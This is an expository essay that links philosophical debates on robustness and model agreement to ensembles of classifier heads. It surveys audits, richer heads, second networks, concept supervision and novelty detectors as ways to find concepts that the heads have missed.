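Philosophers of science have argued about the same inference for decades, but with scientific models instead of classifier heads. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins proposed studying a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify the rest in different ways. If they all gave similar results, those results would depend relatively little on the details of any one model. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, quotes Levins's best-known line, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

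A standard example concerns predators and their prey. In the Lotka–Volterra model, the prey population V and the predator population P change according to

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is how readily predators catch prey, and b is how efficiently they turn prey into offspring. Both populations stay constant when the prey population V is m/(ab) and the predator population P is r/a. A poison that kills both species raises m and lowers r, so the balance shifts towards more prey and fewer predators. Many other models, with different simplifications, give the same result. They all share the assumption that predators reduce the prey population and prey increase the predator population.

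Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models establishes a result only if we know that one of the models is true. If one is true and they all imply the result, the result must be true. But if every model is false, or we don't know whether any is true, it's unclear why their agreement should count as evidence. Levins's models all contain simplifications, so the first case rarely applies.

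This is the same requirement as in the unanimity guarantee, where one of the consistent heads has to be the intended concept. Orzack and Sober's objection shows that agreement can still raise confidence without it only if we make further assumptions. In the calculation with three possibilities, those assumptions were the probabilities of agreement, and agreement raised confidence from 60% to 86% although nobody knew whether any head was right.

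Defenders of robustness have tried to supply those assumptions. As Harris explains, Kuorikoski and colleagues (2010) separate a model's claims about the causal mechanism from the false assumptions that only make the mathematics manageable. If a result survives when modellers replace one set of false assumptions with another, it probably doesn't depend on either set. They argue that agreement supports the result when the different assumptions are independent in the right way. Michael Weisberg, another defender, is more cautious. In his view, robustness analysis identifies a link between the shared mechanism and the result, but confirmation has to come from elsewhere.

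Harris argues that the kind of independence Kuorikoski and colleagues need is not available, and contrasts models with bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that the person weighs 300 pounds, because the weight causes each reading. Otherwise, several unrelated faults would have to produce the same number. Models don't measure the world in this way, so the truth of a conclusion does not by itself explain why several models with false assumptions all imply it.

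Heads fall between scales and models. Their predictions depend causally on the input, as a scale's reading depends on a weight, but all the signals pass through the same φ(x). They are like several displays connected to one spring. If the displays agree, none of them is faulty, but the spring may still be. Kuorikoski and colleagues' argument similarly supports only the conclusion that the shared answer doesn't depend on the last-layer weights that vary between heads. It doesn't support what the heads share, including the features and the restrictions on the head class.

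In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) asked whether agreement among climate models meets the conditions that would make it significant. One way to justify trusting a shared prediction is to show that at least one of the models is probably right about it. This condition is weaker than Orzack and Sober's, because a model can be false in many respects and still be right about one prediction. It matches the weaker condition for a single input, where it's enough that some consistent head gives the right answer. Parker concluded that, on the arguments considered, agreement among the climate models of the time neither showed that a prediction was likely to be true nor justified a significant increase in confidence.

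Dethier argues in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* that agreement misleads more because of the questions being asked than because of the models. Agreement reliably indicates confirmation only when the hypotheses being compared exclude one another. For a picture of a cow on grass, "this is a cow" and "this is a camel" exclude each other, but "this is a cow" and "this is grass" don't. Agreement on the label "cow" therefore can't show whether the heads have detected the cow or the grass.

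### When unanimity suggests a fault

Agreement can even lower confidence if a fault would produce it more reliably than the truth would. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a Roman pot dug up in Britain. The pot is equally likely to be British or Italian, and a test for a trace element is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element. The test is positive 90% of the time for these pots, half of which are British and half Italian.

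The probability that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five positive results in a row. It falls to 62% after 20 and approaches 50% as the run continues. An ordinary British pot would almost certainly have given some negative results by the 20th test, so the unbroken run suggests an added ingredient.

Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to police line-ups. They estimate from experimental data that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They assume that 1% of line-ups are so biased that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the probability of guilt is 94% after three unanimous witnesses, but falls to 59% after ten and 52% after thirteen. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

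Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court. Twenty-three judges heard most capital cases, and at least 13 had to vote for conviction, but if all 23 did, the defendant went free. Gunn and colleagues' model supports the rule, although they acknowledge that real judges talk to one another and so don't vote independently.

In another example from Gunn and colleagues, repeating a test stops helping but does no harm. Cryptographic programs often use a randomised test to check whether a number is prime. A number that is not prime passes each round at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should reduce the risk of error to 1 in 2¹²⁸. But a stray memory error can change the program so that it accepts every number. They put the chance of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion over a month. After about 21 rounds, this fault is more likely than a chance error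 in the test, and further rounds barely reduce the total risk.

With the illustrative numbers for heads, unanimity is still evidence that the heads have learned the right concept, because heads that have learned it are unanimous more often (0.95) than heads that have not (0.8). But heads with the wrong concept could agree more often, since a crude rule such as "green means cow" is easy to apply consistently, while heads that have learned the right concept may make mistakes on difficult pictures. Benoit and colleagues' pairs of networks agreed more often on inaccurate rules for bird photographs than on the true labels.

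Suppose each extra head agrees with probability 0.98 if the concept is identified and with probability 1 if it is inexpressible. If fifty more heads all agree, the odds that the concept is identified rather than inexpressible fall from 7.1:1 to 2.6:1. Even with ordinary ambiguity ruled out, confidence that the concept is identified falls to 72%.

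## What evidence from outside the ensemble can reveal a missing concept?

The most direct evidence is a set of true labels for randomly chosen inputs on which the heads agree. If the heads often share a mistake, some of these labels will differ from their predictions, whatever caused the mistake. Other checks help locate the cause by changing the heads, the features or the measurements, but most of them need labels too.

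### Labels that never reach the agreed inputs

Methods designed to need few labels usually request them only where the heads disagree. In DivDis, Lee and colleagues rank every target input x by the total distance between the heads' predictions, Σ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|, over all pairs of heads. They label the top 16 or so inputs and keep the head that is most accurate on them.

Suppose two heads disagree on 300 of 1,000 target pictures. One head is right about all 300, but both are wrong about 140 of the other 700. The 16 labels go to the pictures where the heads disagree most, so the better head scores 16 out of 16, although its accuracy on the whole sample is 86%. With two heads and two classes, exactly one head is right on each disputed picture, so no label there can show that both are wrong.

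If the heads agree on everything, the ranking still picks 16 inputs where their probabilities differ slightly. Both heads then get the same score, and a low score would reveal a shared mistake. But DivDis only compares the heads' scores with each other, so a designer has to check whether that score is low.

The saving in labels is large. On data with complete correlation, DivDis with 4 target labels beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

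Active learning algorithms can skip inputs whose labels could reveal a missing concept. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes algorithms that keep a set of candidate classifiers guaranteed to contain the target rule. If all the candidates agree on an input, the target rule agrees too, so a label would add nothing and the algorithm skips the input. This reasoning fails when the intended concept isn't among the candidates, because they can then all be wrong.

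A simple remedy is to reserve some labels for random inputs. In each round, the algorithm in *Active learning using region-based sampling* (2023) makes one "background" query, drawn at random from all inputs, and at most one query near an uncertain point, so at least half its labels go to random inputs. Lee and colleagues point out that random queries have another advantage, since people can label the inputs before the heads are trained.

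### Auditing the agreed inputs

An audit starts with a random sample of n inputs on which the heads agree. People label them without seeing the heads' answers, and the designers count the contradictions. If the heads are wrong on a share π of agreed inputs, the probability that n checks find no error is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean audit at 95% confidence:

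π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect.

| Random checks, all clean | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17.1% | 18.8% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

One error in 300 checks raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%. The limit applies only to inputs on which the heads agree. If they agree on 70% of the target data, 1% of those inputs is 0.7% of the whole.

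Frequent errors show up much sooner. In the example with shape, colour and texture, the heads were wrong on half the inputs where they agreed. Five random checks would find at least one of those errors 97% of the time. At an error rate of 10%, 29 checks would find at least one 95% of the time.

Chang and Zhang work out how many checks it takes to estimate the rate of missed items to a chosen accuracy. The agents in their screening model pass a share a of all items to the assessor, who never sees the rest. H is the share of all items that are relevant but that the agents didn't pass. An audit of n₀ random items from the unseen group estimates H to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

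n₀ ≥ (1 − a)² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For classifier heads, the unseen items correspond to the agreed inputs, and H corresponds to the share of target inputs on which the heads agree and are wrong. Chang and Zhang's example has 1,000 items, 800 of them unseen, with an accuracy of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence. The formula gives 473 audits. An exact calculation requires only 192, because it uses the actual probabilities for a sample from 800 items, while the formula relies on a more general inequality. The formula doesn't include the number of agents, so adding heads doesn't increase the number of audits it requires.

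They also compare an audit with adding another agent. Three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers submitted to a hypothetical venue, and experts accept 120 of them. If the reviewers' finds are not negatively correlated, their small overlap implies that the reviewers missed at least 150 acceptable papers. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would add at most 30. An audit of 192 unseen papers would find at least 36 on average and would also provide an estimate of how many the reviewers had missed. The fourth reviewer could require much less expert reading, though, since experts would have to read only its new nominations.

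### What a clean audit can miss

A random sample can miss rare mistakes. If cows on beaches make up 0.2% of the pictures on which the heads agree, there is a 55% chance that 300 random checks include none of them. A designer can sample beach pictures separately, but only after suspecting a problem with beaches.

The limit also applies only to the mix of inputs that the designers sampled. If a farm moves its herd to the coast, cows on beaches could rise from 0.2% of pictures to 20%, and the earlier audit's limit would not apply to the new mix.

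Labellers make mistakes too. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harmful events before drawing conclusions from a report of none. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured the mistakes of one person who checked labels in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult photographs. On control images with known answers, the annotator never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones, a rough figure because there were only 14 wrong labels. Correcting for these misses raised the estimated share of wrong labels in the benchmark from 36% to 44%. If labellers missed 29% of the heads' mistakes in an audit, 300 checks that found no mistakes would put the upper limit on the heads' error rate at about 1.4% instead of 1%.

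That correction assumes that the labellers' mistakes are unrelated to the heads'. In a simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), an annotator's random errors shrank the estimated effect of a treatment from 1.0 to about 0.62. Two other annotators were more accurate overall, but their systematic errors distorted the estimate more. Similarly, if people who label chest X-rays rely on the drain to spot a collapsed lung, they will overlook untreated patients just as the heads do, and hiring more labellers with the same habit wouldn't help.

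The heads can also contradict a label because the label is wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models' answers to 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions (8.9%), every usable answer was the same and contradicted the reference answer. A separate analysis of the benchmark, using fresh human labels, found labelling errors at a rate of the same order. Designers should therefore have each contradicted label independently checked before concluding that the heads are wrong.

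### Richer heads on the same features

If the features retain the intended concept but no permitted head can express it, a richer head can expose the problem, as adding the product ab did for the light with two switches. This change takes little compute because the network stays frozen.

CLIP often fails to match a picture to its caption when the match depends on which object has which colour. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image features to detect a red sphere among objects that shared its colour or its shape. The classifiers succeeded, so the features contained the pairing of colour and shape, and the caption matching had failed to use it.

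Linear heads can also miss information. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compared them with two-layer networks on the same frozen features, using images built from combinations of attributes. When training included half the combinations, the two-layer networks raised accuracy from 71% to 80% on features from a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels, but lowered it from 67% to 65% on features from a ResNet-50 pretrained with ImageNet labels.

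*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) gives a more extreme case. The paper removed from several models' features everything a linear predictor could use to recover a material's chemical composition. It then tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from what remained. A linear predictor explained none of the variation, while a method based on decision trees explained 68 to 95% of it.

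*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that the success of an unrestricted head may reflect the head's power more than the features. A head can't create information that the features lack, but it can memorise its training examples. Designers should therefore test it on new inputs where the intended concept and rival concepts give different labels.

All these tests used labels for the missing concept. Without such labels, richer heads can only produce new disagreements, and an unrestricted class contains heads that disagree about every new input. A new disagreement is a reason to request a label, but it isn't evidence that any head has learned the intended concept.

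Richer heads also can't recover what the features have lost. In *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026) used satellite pictures of tropical cyclones to predict the air pressure at each storm's centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They fitted linear heads to frozen features from six kinds of pretrained encoder, and all did worse on intense storms. They also tried two richer heads on features from DINOv3, the strongest encoder in their test. A head that always guessed the average pressure would have an error of 1.

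| Head on DINOv3 features | Error, moderate storms | Error, intense storms |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Transformer | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The features of intense storms were closer together and varied along about 60% fewer effective dimensions, which suggests that the encoder had partly merged them.

### A second network with different pretraining

A second network can reveal a distinction that the first has lost. Designers can search for pairs of inputs that the first network represents similarly and the second represents differently, as *Eyes Wide Shut?* did with CLIP and DINOv2. The search needs no labels, but a person has to judge whether the two inputs in each pair should have different labels.

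*un²CLIP* (2025) describes a benchmark of such pairs that covers nine kinds of visual difference, such as direction, quantity and viewpoint, with 15 pairs for each. The two networks also organise ordinary photographs differently. In *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025), CLIP grouped dogs mainly by posture instead of breed. CLIP's features may still encode breed, but it would be sensible to test this before using them to classify dogs.

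Finding merged pairs is easier than repairing the features. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) trained three versions of CLIP to match DINOv2's features more closely. Accuracy on the benchmark rose by 2.2 to 3.0 percentage points, or three to four more pairs out of 135.

Comparing two networks doesn't reveal a gap they share. All six kinds of encoder in Yao and colleagues' study did worse on intense cyclones, so comparing any two of them might not have revealed the problem. Separately trained models also share mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time. Shuffling the answers between questions reduced this to 26 to 27%.

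### The raw input or another sensor

A model trained directly on the raw input can recover information that a pretrained network dropped. Yao and colleagues trained a small image network from scratch on the cyclone pictures, and its average error on intense storms was 0.40, lower than either richer head achieved on the frozen features. The two experiments scale their errors slightly differently, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the pictures evidently contain useful information about pressure in intense storms.

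That network learned from pressure measurements for thousands of storms. If the only source labels are completely correlated, a model trained on the raw input may learn the same easy rule as the heads, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the rule is correct. The designers would still need labels that distinguish the intended concept from competing ones.

If the input never contained the concept, only another measurement can reveal it, such as a colour camera for sorting red and green tomatoes. Yao and colleagues mention wildfires, where a thermal sensor can saturate once flames fill a pixel. A fiercer fire then produces the same reading, so every model that uses the sensor has the same gap. Better measurements can be hard to get. Satellites photograph cyclones everywhere, but direct measurements of the atmosphere are sparse over the oceans.

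### Labels for named concepts

Designers who can name the concepts that matter can train the network to predict them. In a *concept bottleneck model*, a network predicts a list of human concepts, and a simple head then uses only those predictions to choose a label.

*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) tested how far such concepts can be trusted, using pictures of coloured shapes with ten yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the shape was red. With full weight on the concept labels, the model classified every picture correctly and its concepts matched the true ones 98.5% of the time. With a hundredth of that weight, it still classified 99.6% of pictures correctly, but its concepts matched only 51.6% of the time, which is about chance.

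Pairing the concept detector from one training run with the head from another can also expose the failure. These mixed pairs classified every picture correctly when the concept labels had full weight, but only 20.5% of pictures when the labels had a hundredth of that weight. Guessing among the five classes would give 20%.

Adding heads helped much less than adding concept supervision. At a tenth of the full weight, training the detector with five heads instead of one raised the accuracy of mixed pairs from 26% to 49%, but the match with the true concepts rose only from 57% to 62%.

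This approach works only for concepts on the list, and the concept labels can also be ambiguous. For example, if every labelled wing appears against a blue background, the detector may learn to detect blue backgrounds instead of wings.

### What errors on source data can reveal

Under complete correlation, high accuracy on the source data can't reveal a missing concept. C and its rival give every source input the same label, so a head that follows either one makes no errors. Testing on held-out source data doesn't help, because the correlation holds there too.

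The error that remains on the source data can reveal a missing concept when that data includes exceptions. For example, if the data contained all four positions of the two light switches equally often, even the best linear head would get a quarter of the examples wrong. This error should be measured on held-out examples, since a large network can memorise the exceptions it trained on.

A few exceptions in the training data can be enough to reveal a missing concept. In the standard version of Waterbirds, a head that used only the background would be wrong on about 5% of the training pictures. Lee and colleagues found that the training settings with the best held-out source accuracy on Waterbirds also tended to do well on the worst target group, and these exceptions may explain why.

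Leftover error has other possible causes, which designers can test starting with the one that takes the least effort. They can first relabel the source examples that the heads get wrong, in case the original labels are incorrect. They can then try a richer head on the same features. If the held-out error falls, the original head class was probably too narrow. If it falls only with a different network, the features were probably the problem. If nothing lowers it, the input may lack the necessary information.

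### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A *novelty detector* flags inputs that look unlike the training data. If it flagged a cow on a beach, a person could check the picture even though the heads agreed. But many detectors compute their scores from the classifier's own features, φ(x). If a new input has the same φ(x) as a source input, such a detector gives both the same score, so the new input looks just as familiar as the source input.

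Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a detector could pick out dogs. The detector measured how far each picture's features lay from those of the training classes. It rated a random dog picture as more unusual than a random picture of a familiar class only 53.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. Training had never required the network to separate dogs from cats, and their features overlapped heavily.

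A better measure of distance would not fully solve this. Li and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the features of four ImageNet networks to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Even with examples of both kinds, the classifiers couldn't clearly separate the harder sets. Detectors that rely on low confidence have the same problem, because the network computes its confidence from the same features.

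Pretraining without labels may not reveal the missing concept either. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that out-of-distribution detection must fail if the features this training relies on are independent of those that determine the label. Standard benchmarks can hide this failure because their familiar and unfamiliar images differ in many other ways.

A detector is more useful when the features keep the concept but the heads can't express it. In the light example, the position with both switches up differs from all three source positions, so a detector could flag it even though every linear head confidently gives the same wrong answer. When the features have lost texture, the detector won't flag an input with a new texture but a familiar shape and colour.

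### What each check can detect and what it costs

| Check | What it can detect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit of agreed inputs | Any shared mistake that is common enough to appear in the sample | About 300 labels for a 1% limit, and a new audit when the inputs change |
| Richer heads on the same features | A concept that the features keep but the original heads can't express | Little computing, plus labels that separate the concept from its rivals |
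| Second pretrained network | Inputs that the first network merges and the second separates | Running another network, plus a person to judge the pairs |
| Model trained on the raw input | Information that the pretrained features dropped | A full training run and many labels |
| Another sensor | Information that the original input never contained | New equipment and measurements |
| Labels for named concepts | Whether the network represents each concept on the list | Labels for every concept |
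| Held-out source error | A missing concept, if the source data contains exceptions | Very little, plus fresh labels for the errors |
| Novelty detector | Inputs whose features differ from those in the source data | Little computing, plus people to check the flagged inputs |
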